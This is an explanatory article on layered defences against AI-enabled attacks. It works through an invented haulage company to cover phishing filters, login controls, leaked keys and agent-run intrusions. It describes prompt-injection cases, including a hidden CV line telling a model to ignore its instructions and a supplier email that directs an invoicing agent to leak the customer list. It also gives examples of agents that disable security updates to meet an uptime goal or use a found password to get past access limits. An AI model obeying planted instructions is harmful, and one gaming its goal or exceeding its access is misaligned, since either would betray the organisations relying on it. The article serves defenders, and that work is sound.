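# Layered defences against AI-enabled attacks: conventional security controls and AI-specific safeguards

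## Which attacks and which defences are meant?

A computer intrusion is unauthorised entry into someone else's computers, usually to steal data, spy, or lock files and demand money to unlock them. Organisations defend themselves with measures such as email filters, login checks, software updates and programs that watch computers and networks for unusual behaviour. No single measure stops every attack, so security engineers layer them, a practice called defence in depth.

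Attackers now use language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write fraudulent messages, find flaws in software and carry out parts of a break-in. Organisations have also connected language models to their own mail, files and accounts, and attackers can target those models. An AI-enabled attack is one in which AI does part of the attacker's work, or in which the attacker gets in through an AI agent (a language model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps). The term covers three situations that look very different to a defender.

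### Three situations behind one phrase

"AI-enabled attack" most often means that a person uses AI to attack an ordinary network. The target need not own any AI, and the AI's share of the work varies widely. In the simplest cases, a chatbot polishes a phishing message (a fraudulent message that tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a hostile file). AI had a larger role in LAMEHUG, hostile software that Russian state-sponsored hackers deployed against Ukrainian targets in 2025. It carried no ready-made attack commands and requested them from a language model while it ran. AI does the most in AI-run intrusions, where a human sets the goal and AI agents choose and carry out most steps. In September 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, detected a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored using Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The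 agents did 80 to 90% of the work, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who describe both this case and LAMEHUG in a study led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

Forecasts have not kept up well with AI's ability to attack networks. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. By April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had found two models that could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help, though only on small and weakly defended networks.

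A person can also attack someone else's AI agent. The attacker may not use AI at all, since a few sentences typed by hand can be enough. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that monitors a mailbox. The attacker sends a phishing email containing instructions for the agent, and the agent downloads malware.

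Finally, an agent can overstep its authority with no outside attacker involved. The same agencies describe a hypothetical agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. An agent goes further if it is denied access during a harmless task, finds a colleague's password in a file and uses it to break in.

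### An intrusion, step by step

Analysts usually describe intrusions with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the organisation MITRE maintains. It has 14 categories of activity, but four broader steps are enough to follow most break-ins: foothold, escalation, movement between machines, and theft or damage. The example here is Harbeck Freight, an invented haulage company with 300 employees, a website where customers track their shipments, a file server, a customer database and two people who look after security.

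The foothold is the attacker's first working access. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a company report, draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Among those not caused by mistakes or insiders' misuse, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31%, through phishing in 16% and with stolen passwords or keys in 13%.

Each route into Harbeck has a different control. For phishing messages, the mail filter checks the sender's address, the links and attachments, and often the wording. For stolen passwords, the login control checks for a second proof of identity and may also compare the device and location with the employee's usual ones. The strongest version is phishing-resistant login, in which a cryptographic key works only with the genuine site, so a fake site collects nothing it can reuse. For a flaw in the tracking website, a patch removes the flaw if Harbeck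 has installed it, but doesn't detect attacks. Exploit detection can catch some attacks on unpatched flaws by monitoring the requests that reach the website and what its software does next, such as suddenly opening a command line. It matters most for a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix.

Suppose a clerk in invoicing opens a malicious attachment, and an attacker gains control of one laptop with the clerk's limited rights. The attacker then tries to gain more rights. This is called escalation, and it often involves searching for an administrator's password that someone left unprotected. Least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the rights its task needs, is enforced here by access checks that compare every request with the account's list of rights. Endpoint detection software on each machine records processes, files and connections,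 and raises an alarm when a program starts reading the memory where the machine keeps passwords.

The attacker uses better credentials to move from the laptop to the file server and then to the database, which is known as lateral movement. Internal firewalls control which machines may connect to each other. Network monitoring records which machines connect, when, and how much data they exchange, so an invoicing laptop that opens sessions on twenty servers in an hour stands out.

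Finally, the attacker copies out the customer database, or encrypts the files and demands a ransom. Outbound traffic controls check where data is going and sometimes how much is being sent. Backups allow encrypted files to be restored, but they don't detect the attack. The security team can contain the attack at any point after the first alarm by cutting off a compromised account or machine, provided someone reads the alarm in time.

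Attackers use AI more in some of these steps than in others. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly hostile software, while only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. So attackers mostly used the AI on their own computers, where none of Harbeck's controls operate. The balance is shifting, however. Between the two halves of the year, requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%, while requests for help with finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. The sample covers only one company's models, and only users whom Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail.

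### Agents, prompt injection and safeguards in the model

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is ordinary software wrapped around such a model. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model, a memory, a set of tools and the environment on which the tools act. Some tools, such as web search, only fetch information, while others change things by writing files, sending mail or running commands. To update a file, an agent plans the steps, calls one tool to read the file, writes the new text and calls another tool to save it. A conventional program follows steps a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an agent can work out its steps as it goes, partly from what it has just read. This flexibility makes agents useful but also vulnerable. Suppose Harbeck sets up an agent for the invoicing desk that reads suppliers'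 mail, looks things up in the customer database and sends replies.

Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants text in material that the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, an NCSC technical director, gives the example of recruiting software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. This is indirect injection, because the candidate does not interact with the software directly. In direct injection, the attacker controls part of what the user submits to the agent.

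The comparison with SQL injection in the title explains why the problem is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as commands. A language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. Marking some passages as "data" only adds more text to that stream, and the model may still follow instructions in those passages. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated, and that designers should plan for the remaining risk.

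Model-level safeguards are the protections that a model's developer trains into it or runs around it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that sort requests into acceptable and suspect), and monitor and ban accounts. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block some requests immediately, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft, and that the company routes riskier work with legitimate uses through a verification programme for defenders. When an attacker uses AI, these safeguards apply to the attacker's model, and Harbeck can neither buy nor configure them. They also affect only people who use the developer's service. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that attackers already spread the steps of an attack across several models and vendors, and they worry about capable open models that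 run on an attacker's own hardware, where no provider can intervene.

### What each kind of defence examines

Conventional controls examine addresses, files, rights and behaviour. AI-specific defences, which include model-level safeguards and controls built into an agent, examine what a text means, what instructions it contains, and whether the person giving them is authorised to do so.

An attack on Harbeck's invoicing agent shows the difference. The attacker takes over a real supplier's mailbox and sends the agent a message about a late payment, which also contains text telling it to include the customer list in its reply. The mail filter finds a genuine address, no attachment and no link. The agent logs in with its own valid key, is allowed to read the customer list and send mail, and replies to a known business partner. Every check passes because none of them tests whether an outsider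 is giving the agent orders. To detect that, a defence has to consider what the text says and where it came from.

An AI-specific defence that interprets text cannot help when a person logs in to the file server at three in the morning with an administrator's stolen password, because there is no text to interpret. Login control and network monitoring have to detect or stop the intrusion.

The line between conventional controls and AI-specific safeguards is a little blurry in practice. Mail filters that analyse wording still count as conventional, since they do not depend on what an AI model is told. Least privilege, also a conventional control, can prevent most of the harm from an injection. If the invoicing agent cannot open the full customer list, the planted text achieves little. David C recommends relying more on such limits, which contain no language model, than on trying to keep hostile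 text out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise want organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks, and their prerequisites for agents are mostly familiar controls such as strong authentication and short-lived credentials.

Breach data give this view some support. More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reported a breach that targeted their AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%), neither of which is specific to AI. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of the affected organisations lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 40% of all the organisations reported using such controls, so the 92% should be compared with a baseline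 of roughly 60%.

### Where the idea of layers comes from

Defence in depth, as used here, owes much to safety engineering. Its best-known illustration is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a University of Manchester psychologist who studied human error. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, each weakness is a hole, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the history of the Swiss cheese model. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, brought the idea of successive defences from reactor design, where cooling systems, automatic responses to pressure and temperature, and confined spaces each help stop a fault from becoming a catastrophe. In 1987 he drew overlapping planes, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee suggested the comparison to cheese in the early 1990s. The version that became famous appeared in the British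 Medical Journal in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), which argues against blaming individuals and for building defences that avert errors or limit their effects.

Reason also separated active failures from latent conditions, a distinction that applies well to security. The clerk who opens the attachment commits an active failure. The unpatched website and the agent with overly broad rights are latent conditions that may have existed for months. Reason thought organisations should concentrate on latent conditions because they can find these in advance, whereas nobody can predict which clerk will open which attachment.

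Unlike an industrial accident, an intrusion involves someone searching for the holes in the defences. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that AI increases this difference. Older automated attacks ran the same routine on every machine, so one patch or shared signature could stop them all, whereas an agent that adapts at each step can keep looking for another way through. The Swiss cheese model cannot show how far the protection of separate layers multiplies against such an attacker, so this has to be measured.

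### How common AI-enabled attacks are

The most widely quoted figures come from the annual Cost of a Data Breach report, which the Ponemon Institute researches for IBM, a seller of security products. The 2025 edition found that attackers had used AI in 16% of breaches, most often for AI-generated phishing (37%) and deepfake impersonation (35%), which uses faked audio or video of a real person. ITPro's *AI breaches aren't just a scare story any more* quotes the passage, and SC Media has repeated the 16% and 37% without naming the report. The 2026 edition, which covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026, put the share at one in four malicious breaches, a rise of 56%.

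The mix of attacks also changed. Deepfake impersonation made up 45% of AI-driven attacks in the new edition, with AI-enabled malware and AI-generated phishing at 19% each, according to a law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The phishing figure probably reflects victims' ability to notice a faked voice but not to tell whether AI wrote a well-written message, rather than attackers losing interest in AI-written emails. If so, the phishing figure is too low, and the total may be too.

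Verizon's report, which draws partly on data from Anthropic, measures how attackers use AI and how new the resulting malware is. The median attacker researched or used AI help in 15 documented techniques. Nearly all of the AI-assisted malware was of a kind defenders had seen before. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known earlier example, and the median technique already had 55. The data end in November 2025, before the release of the strongest models of 2026.

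## Do phishing filters still work when AI writes the message?

If readers cannot tell that AI wrote a phishing email, the mail filter has to stop it on grounds other than its wording. Most of a filter's checks have little to do with wording, so AI weakens the text check and leaves the others largely unchanged. The larger problem is probably the messages that get through, because people are more likely to click on them.

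### What a filter checks

When a message for Harbeck's invoicing clerk arrives, the mail server first uses three standards to check whether it comes from the domain it names, the part of the address after the @ sign. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks that the message came from one of them. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver verifies with a key the owner has published. Neither standard requires the domain it checks to match the "From" address that the clerk sees, so a fraudster could pass both with his own domain while displaying a supplier's. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the visible one, and lets the owner ask receivers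 to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

These checks establish which domain sent a message, but not whether the sender is honest. An attacker can pass all three by registering a lookalike domain with one letter changed or by taking over a real supplier's mailbox. Organisations also weaken the checks by setting overrides, often because a supplier's invoices kept landing in the spam folder. An override tells the filter to deliver certain mail whatever the checks find. Malicious messages that forged familiar business-service domains exposed this risk in the third quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026).

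The filter then checks the reputation of the sending server, the domain and each link. A domain registered yesterday or reported by other recipients scores badly. Attackers respond by putting the link in a QR code, which is an image, so many scanners don't find it. ETV Bharat's *QR Code Phishing Fastest-Growing Email Threat In Q1 2026, Microsoft Warns* (2026) reports that Microsoft counted 7.6 million such attacks in January and 18.7 million in March. Attackers also put a fake CAPTCHA, a test that asks visitors to prove they are human, in front of the phishing page, so that an automated scanner is less likely to reach it.

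The filter opens suspicious attachments in a sandbox, a disposable virtual computer where software checks whether the file starts other programs or contacts an unknown server. Finally, a classifier analyses the text. The simplest classifiers are trained on thousands of labelled messages to estimate how much each word or phrase raises the odds of phishing. The filter combines the classifier's score with the results of the other checks and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more phishing but also blocks more legitimate mail.

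After delivering a message, some filters check its links again when the reader clicks on them, and can remove the message from mailboxes if later reports show that it was malicious.

### What AI removes and what it leaves

Bad grammar used to help both filters and readers spot phishing, but repeated wording was probably more useful. If a campaign sent the same text to 50,000 people, one reported copy could be enough for filters to recognise and block the rest. AI lets attackers remove both signals at almost no cost. *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers think AI turns spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to one person, into a mass operation.

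Filters can still check where a message comes from and where its links lead, however well AI writes it. A new domain has no history, and the attacker still needs a fake login page at an address that does not belong to the company it imitates. Detectors can use that mismatch to identify the page. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system called PhishLLM, which uses a language model's knowledge of which domains belong to which brands. PhishLLM found six times as many previously unknown phishing pages as older methods.

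In August 2025, Microsoft blocked a phishing campaign sent from a small business's hijacked mailbox, so the sender was a genuine account. The attackers addressed each message to the mailbox itself and hid the real targets in the blind-copy field. The attachment looked like a PDF but was an SVG, an image format that can contain scripts. Opening it took the reader to a CAPTCHA page, which would very probably have led to a fake login page. The attackers disguised the script's function as a long series of business terms such as "revenue" and "shares", and included an invisible chart that made the file look like a sales dashboard. Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) concludes that a language model had probably written the code.

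Security Copilot, Microsoft's own AI assistant, reached that conclusion from the code's long descriptive names ending in random characters, over-engineered structure, generic comments in formal business language, and technically correct but unnecessary declarations. Analysts used these details to judge who or what had written the code, but the filter relied mostly on older, simpler signs: a message addressed to its own sender, an image file named as a PDF, a link to a domain already associated with phishing, and a website that tracked and profiled its visitors. The code was disguised in a new way, but the filter treated any disguise as suspicious.

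This account comes from the vendor whose product caught the attack, and the campaign was small. Attackers can also remove some of these signals. A fresh domain would have avoided the reputation check, and a differently addressed message would have looked more normal. But these attackers would have had to change their infrastructure and methods, because better text from a chatbot would not have helped.

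Law enforcement can also attack phishing infrastructure. In March 2026 Microsoft and Europol disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out ready-made phishing tools. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the following quarter reports that phishing volume linked to the service was 92% below its earlier average. No improvement in AI-written text prevented that fall. But total phishing fell much less, from about 8.3 billion emails detected by Microsoft in the first quarter to 7.6 billion in the second. By the end of the third quarter, phishing was rising sharply again.

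### Tests on AI-written text

Researchers have mostly tested how well filters analyse text, the part that AI ought to weaken, and it does get weaker. In *SoK*, a review of 56 papers that they have since updated, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran ten existing detectors, without retraining them, on collections of human-written and AI-written messages. Nine of the ten did worse on the AI-written collections, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for sorting no better than chance.

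The size of the drop varied by filter. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. SpamAssassin, a long-established open-source filter, fell from 0.45 to 0.31, while Rspamd, another open-source filter, fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. A filter that does well against one model's phishing may do badly against another's. When the researchers held the writing procedure constant, SecureNet scored 0.64 on messages from Llama, Meta's open model, and 0.19 on messages from Claude.

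One reason for the decline is that legitimate senders use AI too. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly messages used persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority, flattery and scarcity. In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on every combination of techniques. In AI-written mail the difference almost disappeared, because AI made both kinds of message more persuasive, often with a larger increase for the legitimate ones. A classifier trained to treat a warm and urgent tone as a sign of phishing will now find that tone in ordinary business mail.

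Phishing from language models resembles legitimate mail more closely than older phishing does, according to *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026). *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites experiments in which rewording phishing emails with a language model substantially lowered detection by Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial product Proofpoint. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), two simple text classifiers caught between 67% and 80% of 88 AI-written messages. That test set was probably too small and too easy. The researchers had generated about 300 messages and discarded most of them as unconvincing, which suggests that the models tended to avoid writing good phishing or that the prompts were poor.

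These tests mainly measure how well filters judge message text, and are less informative about whole filters. Chen and colleagues studied message content but not how attackers register domains and deliver mail, so SpamAssassin and Rspamd had little of the sender evidence they normally use. The drop from 0.45 to 0.31 is therefore a better estimate of how much the filters' content analysis declines than of how much more phishing will reach the inbox.

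Incident data cover whole defences, but they can't isolate the effect of AI. Microsoft's latest annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026. According to Help Net Security's summary, phishing was the way in for 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft's incident responders investigated, up from 7% a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* attributes part of the rise to convincing AI-written messages, but adds that the share of incidents that began with social engineering, or tricking people, fell from 15% to 7%. Since that is less than the phishing share, the two categories must be separate. Together they rose from 22% to 30%, a real increase but much smaller than the rise in phishing alone. These are shares of successful intrusions, so they also depend on how often other routes worked, and they don't show what fraction of phishing the filters missed.

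### Who clicks on what gets through

In the best-known experiment on AI-written phishing, from 2024, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then randomly sent each person one of four kinds of message. The control group got an ordinary scam email, lightly adapted to a university audience. Human experts used established persuasion techniques to write the second group's email, an invitation to join research projects. For the third group, an AI tool researched each person online, built a profile and wrote a personal message. The fourth group got messages from the same tool, which a human corrected where necessary.

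| Message | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a human | 56% |

AI did about as well as the experts. With about 25 people in each group, the gap between 54% and 56% is less than one person. The bigger difference was in efficiency. Researching one person and writing the email took about 34 minutes by hand, while the automated process cost about four cents. An attacker who could once send an expert-quality email only to the finance director can now send one to each of Harbeck's 300 employees.

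The experiment measured clicks, not stolen passwords, and people who have signed up for marketing emails may be more willing to click than accounts staff. It also incidentally showed filters working. When the researchers tried to use real scam emails as the control, many mail programs blocked them, often because the text or links had already been reported as spam. The researchers rewrote the message until it got through and sent all their emails in batches of ten to avoid spam filters, so the click rates apply only to mail that reaches the inbox.

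SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* reports click rates of 54% and 12%, and profits up to 50 times higher, as findings of Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report*. All three numbers match those in Heiding and colleagues' paper, so they almost certainly come from the same 101 people and shouldn't count as a second result.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) suggests why such messages succeed. Participants rated AI-written messages as slightly more realistic than phishing from an existing archive (4.17 against 3.77). They were less suspicious of messages that seemed more personal and whose senders seemed more credible.

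### An invented month at Harbeck

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests estimating the risk from AI-assisted phishing by splitting it into measurable quantities and recombining them. A much cruder version of this calculation can show how a company becomes less safe even when its filter performs exactly as before.

Every number here is invented except the click rates of 12% and 54%, which come from Heiding and colleagues. In one month Harbeck receives 100,000 legitimate messages and 2,000 phishing messages. Its filter catches 95% of the phishing and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate mail.

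| Invented case | Phishing caught | Phishing delivered | Click rate | Clicks | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 95% | 100 | 12% | 12 | 100 |
| AI-written phishing, same filter | 95% | 100 | 54% | 54 | 100 |
| AI-written phishing, filter weakened | 90% | 200 | 54% | 108 | 100 |
| AI-written phishing, stricter filter | 99% | 20 | 54% | 11 | 500 |

The filter is the same in the first two rows, but the number of clicks rises from 12 to 54. A security team that tracked only the share of phishing caught would miss this increase. To get back to 12 clicks, the filter would have to let through only 22 phishing messages instead of 100, which means catching 98.9%. As the last row shows, this might also block roughly 500 legitimate messages a month, including some customers' orders. Staff would soon ask for overrides, and each override gives attackers another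 address to forge.

The second row is probably too pessimistic, since few attackers would personalise all 2,000 messages as carefully as the experimenters did. But even 12 clicks are too many if a single stolen password gives an attacker access to the network, so the harm depends heavily on what happens after a click. With phishing-resistant login, for example, a click on a fake login page does little harm.

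Training staff is the traditional way to reduce the click rate, but the evidence for it is disappointing. In 2025 researchers at UC San Diego published a randomised trial that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of the university's health system over eight months. Employees who received training after failing a simulation later failed only about two percentage points less often than those who received none. Having recently completed the compulsory annual security course made no measurable difference. A two-point improvement would reduce the 54 clicks in Harbeck's second row to 52. It might still be worth teaching people to report suspicious mail quickly, because one early report lets the filter remove the other copies.

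### Using AI as the filter

A language model can also screen incoming mail by looking at what a message is trying to get the reader to do, which a list of suspicious words cannot do. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the sender, subject and text of 381 emails and asked how likely each was to be suspicious. It flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails, missing ten, and none of the 18 legitimate ones. In an earlier round with 20 emails, models did much better when the researchers asked whether a message was suspicious than when they asked only what its intention was.

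Much stronger models exist now, so today's best may well exceed 97.25%. The zero false positives are the weaker part of the result, because the test included only 18 legitimate messages. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of all legitimate mail would still classify all 18 correctly about one time in twenty. Even a 1% error rate would block 1,000 legitimate messages a month at Harbeck, ten times as many as its hypothetical filter does. The phishing messages were also less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers' own tool wrote 301 of the 363. Settling the question would require a test with many thousands of ordinary business emails, including ones that resemble phishing, such as a notice from a real supplier that has changed banks.

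The operator's instructions to the model also make a great difference. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI agents that decide how to handle incoming mail, and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model. With the worst instructions the researchers could construct, some agents failed on more than 97% of the phishing messages. The paper reports that people fail in about 9 to 20% of simulated attacks. The 97% figure is a worst case, but operators who don't test their instructions on phishing won't know how close they are to it.

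Cost and privacy are further obstacles. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025) judged that running a commercial model such as GPT-4o over an organisation's mail was too expensive and could conflict with good privacy practice, since every message would go to an outside company. Running a small model on the organisation's own server avoids the privacy problem and much of the cost. Another option is to send the language model only the messages that cheaper checks leave in doubt. The model then needs protection against prompt injection.

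### Calls that never reach the filter

Mail filters check only email. Attackers also phone people or call them through workplace software such as Microsoft Teams, and AI can now imitate a particular person's voice or face. LBC's *Voice phishing attacks soar as cyber attackers use AI, Microsoft research finds* reports that malicious voice calls through Teams rose by 502% in a year. *Teams vishing attempts hit ten times last year's baseline*, an article by the vendor Paubox, reports that these calls kept increasing between April and June 2026 while the volume of phishing email fell. These figures cover all malicious calls, so they don't show how many used a synthetic voice.

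Many attackers who call their targets don't need a phishing message. Microsoft's *Help on the line* (2026) describes an intrusion from November 2025 in which someone posing as IT support called several employees of one company through Teams. The first two attempts failed, but the third employee agreed to a remote-support session with Quick Assist, a legitimate Windows tool, and the caller took control of a company computer. The attacker got in without sending a malicious email that a filter could catch or exploiting a software flaw.

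Rules about what a call can authorise work against faked voices and video because they don't depend on anyone spotting the fake. Detection software and training people to listen for oddities both rely on someone's judgement of a recording or a face, and the fakes keep improving. Suppose a supplier's finance director appears on a video call and asks Harbeck's clerk to send Friday's payment to a new bank account. Under a call-back rule, the clerk ends the call and rings the supplier on the number in the signed contract, and the real director will say if the request was fake. Under a payment approval rule, a second employee must separately confirm any new account before the system releases money, so the fraud fails even if the clerk is completely convinced.

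The same rules stop the fraud when it arrives by email, even from a supplier's real mailbox. More broadly, synthetic content pushes security from implicit trust towards explicit verification, according to Microsoft's 2026 report. Call-backs are a cheap example of such verification and predate AI by decades.

Call-back and second-approver checks fail in fairly predictable ways. A clerk who rings the number in the suspicious message, or one the caller has just given, reaches the attacker again. A second approver who joined the same fake call is no longer independent. If managers in a hurry expect staff to skip the procedure, staff learn to obey an urgent voice, which is what the attacker will use. The checks also have to cover more than payments. In the Teams case, employees would have had to refuse remote access to anyone who called them and ring the help desk on its published number instead.

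## Do login controls stop AI agents that hold stolen passwords or keys?

Login controls can stop an attacker who holds an employee's password, however fast his AI agents try it, as long as the login also requires something he doesn't have. They do much less when he holds a program's key, because most programs log in with the key alone. Two attacks from 2026 illustrate the difference, one against firewalls whose administrators relied on passwords and the other starting with an application's key in public code.

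### Why a valid login raises no alarm

Mail filters inspect messages and malware scanners inspect files, so an attacker who signs in with a stolen password gives them nothing malicious to detect. If he has the working password of Harbeck's invoicing clerk and the login requires nothing more, he can sign in through the same web page as the clerk and download documents that the clerk may read. Only an unfamiliar device or location might reveal him.

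Guessing passwords leaves far more traces than logging in with a stolen one, which causes no failed sign-ins. Storm-0940, a hacking group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, used AI agents for password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. One run against Microsoft 365 caused more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, at up to 2,900 a minute, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). A login system can count failures and block whoever causes them, but this doesn't guarantee protection. The group still went from choosing targets to administrator-level access in under three hours.

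Programs also have credentials. Harbeck's tracking website logs in to a database whenever a customer looks up a shipment, using a long random string that may be called an API key, token or client secret. A second login factor, such as a code on a phone or a fingerprint, needs a person to supply it. Nobody is available to do that when the website connects, so the database accepts anyone who presents the string.

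Developers have to store that string where the program can read it, and the easiest place is the code or a settings file next to it. When someone later publishes the code, they publish the string too. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) explains, drawing on Microsoft's documentation, that an intruder who finds the string can blend in with the application's normal work. The intruder can also do whatever the application's permissions allow.

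### Six hundred firewalls, opened with reused passwords

FortiGate is a line of firewalls made by Fortinet. The devices sit between an organisation's network and the internet, and many also run the VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to reach the network from home. Administrators configure them through a management page, which should be reachable only from inside the network.

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the attacker as a financially motivated individual or small group with low to medium skill. The attacker scanned the internet for exposed management pages and tried commonly reused passwords on them, and the devices did not require a second factor. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw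 in the FortiGate software.

The attacker then took each firewall's configuration file, which contained a map of the internal network and recoverable administrator credentials and VPN passwords. AI-written scripts decrypted and sorted these files. The attacker used the VPN credentials to connect to internal networks as if he were an employee, then ran a survey tool, also largely AI-written, to list their machines. In several organisations he copied the complete password database of Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on most Windows networks. He also targeted backup servers, as attackers typically do when preparing to deploy ransomware.

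The attacker in this case mostly used AI as an assistant. He used at least two commercial services, one to write tools and plan attacks and another for help when he got stuck inside a network. In one instance he gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more machines.

The attacker did badly against well-defended targets. He had left his notes on a publicly accessible server, where Amazon's analysts could read them. They list repeated failures because services were patched, the network ports he needed were closed, or the target ran a version without the flaw he tried to exploit. He concluded that one victim's important systems were "well-protected". When automated attacks failed, he usually moved on to an easier target.

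The attacker's private notes are better evidence than most incident reports, since attackers have little reason to invent failures in them. But Amazon doesn't say how many of his attempts failed or succeeded, so nobody can work out how much each control reduced his chances. He also couldn't repair a failed exploit or improvise when a plan didn't fit, and a stronger agent might do both for him today. The "well-protected" organisation is also on Amazon's list of confirmed victims, so he presumably got past its outer login before other defences stopped him.

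### Five minutes from a code search to a key store

ARTEX is software that directs AI agents to find and use weaknesses in a target. Its author published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers adopted it within weeks. The operator types a goal in plain language. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, one agent breaks the goal into checkable targets, another hands out short tasks, and worker agents carry out those tasks with ordinary hacking tools. The workers record what they find, which prompts new tasks.

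Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search the code-sharing site GitHub for applications' secrets. Their agents then logged in as those applications.

In the fastest case, an agent found a client secret in public code and used it to sign in to Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations. It then turned to Azure Key Vault, a cloud store for passwords, encryption keys and other secrets. Its first batch of requests failed because it used the wrong version of the vault's interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one. It was taking data out five minutes after the search began, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored article by an employee of GitGuardian, which sells software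 for detecting leaked secrets.

The five-minute figure comes from one observed case, and Infobae stresses that it isn't an average. The GitGuardian employee places the intrusion in a campaign built on ARTEX, whereas Cybersecurity360 reads Microsoft as attributing this case to agentic software in general. The difference in tools matters little to a defender, because any such agent would have logged in with the same valid secret.

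The 28 seconds seem more significant than the five minutes, because the agent here read the error and corrected its request without help, whereas the FortiGate attacker often gave up when something unexpected went wrong. The tedium of such work has probably given defenders some protection, and it will give them less from now on.

### How easily agents find leaked keys

GitGuardian tested the first step of such attacks. It planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository (a project's store of code), then ran a version of the ARTEX agent with no special secret scanner on it. The credentials were in settings files, on side branches and in the project's history. In every run where the agent investigated at all, it found eight of the nine. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions asked for a general security assessment and didn't mention credentials.

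The researchers added one of the planted keys to the code and removed it in the next change, but the agent still recovered it. Git, the software that records changes to code, keeps every version, so a line deleted from the latest version remains in the previous one. If a developer at Harbeck uploads the database key by mistake and deletes it a minute later, the key disappears from the page that visitors see but still opens the database.

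GitGuardian profits if customers worry about leaked secrets, and the test was small, with nine secrets in one artificial repository. The result is still plausible because the agent needed only search commands that developers use every day. The test covers only finding secrets, because the AI model declined to use the keys.

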